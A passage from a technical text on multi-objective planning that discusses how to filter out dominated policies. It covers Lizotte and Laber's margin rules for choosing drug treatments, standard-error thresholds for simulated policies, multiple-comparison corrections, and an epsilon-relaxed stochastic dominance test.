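| Weighted sums | 2.26 | 100% |
| Pareto dominance | 4.14 | 68% |
| Revised margin rule, without drugs that got a warning | 4.30 | 55% |
| Revised margin rule, strict version | 2.56 | 100% |

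The strict version keeps a drug only if it is undominated under every rule for choosing later treatments. The two filters above it in the table require this under at least one rule. How the planner treats later decisions therefore matters more here than the margin does. The gap between weighted sums and Pareto dominance arises because the weighted-sum method assumes both that utility is linear and that preferences never change.

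Lizotte and Laber argue that, of two acceptable filters, the one that offers more choice is better. That is reasonable with five drugs, but less so with several hundred policies. They counted options but did not test whether doctors or patients made better decisions. All the filters also compare average outcomes, although each patient goes through treatment only once.

### When the averages are only estimates

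A margin can also guard against estimation error, but its size must then depend on the amount of data. In the drug trial, if each of the five drugs had 292 patients and percentiles were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the difference between two drugs' averages would have a standard error of roughly 2.4 points. Lizotte and Laber's margin of 2.5 points is hardly larger. Adjusting for patients' initial condition reduces the error, but estimating results for one type of patient increases it. Lizotte and Laber left this uncertainty to future work.

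Suppose a planner has simulated policies X and Y independently, with n runs each. The standard error of the difference between their averages on objective i is

SEᵢ = √((sᵢ(X)² + sᵢ(Y)²)/n)

where sᵢ is the standard deviation between runs. A simple rule is to discard Y only if X leads by a margin on every objective:

estimated Vᵢ(X) − estimated Vᵢ(Y) > z SEᵢ for every i

If X doesn't really dominate Y, X's true average is no higher than Y's on at least one objective. Y can then be discarded by mistake only if the estimate for that objective is off by more than z standard errors. With z = 1.64, the probability of this mistake is at most about 5%, however many objectives there are. Lizotte and Laber's revised rule lacks this protection because it requires a clear lead on only one objective.

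The required z grows with the number of comparisons. With 256 traffic settings, there are 65,280 ordered pairs, so z has to be about 4.8 to keep the chance of even one mistake below 5%.

This protection also makes it harder to exclude settings that really are dominated. If delays vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, ten runs per setting give a standard error of 2.2 seconds. The margin is then 3.7 seconds for a single comparison and almost 11 seconds for all pairs, so many dominated settings will stay on the list. Reducing the larger margin to 1 second would take about 1,150 runs per setting. Simulating all settings with the same random traffic can reduce this number, because much of the variation then cancels out.

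Without a margin, if Y is truly half a second better than X on one objective and much worse on the others, ten runs will make Y look dominated about 41% of the time. An SER user with a smooth utility function loses little if Y is excluded, because X is only half a second worse on that objective. The loss can be large if the utility function has a jump or the user cares about single runs. Even a margin may not keep the best plan for someone who cares about single runs. In the treatment example, a margin of 0.6 would keep plan 3 but not plan 5.

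Tests that compare whole distributions tend to keep too many policies when the data are simulated, because they are sensitive to rare bad runs. The planner can relax the transport problem for the usual stochastic order by discarding policy Y if all but a small share ε of its probability can be matched to outcomes of policy X that are at least as good in every objective. If utility runs from 0 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best, a user who gets X instead of Y loses at most ε in expected utility.

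With ε = 0.01, a policy that returns (100, 100) with probability 0.99 and (0, 0) otherwise can replace one that always returns (1, 1). Most people would welcome the replacement. But if (0, 0) means a patient's death and the other two outcomes are almost equally good, the patient loses nearly all of the 0.01 that ε allows, which may be too great a loss to accept for a shorter list of policies.
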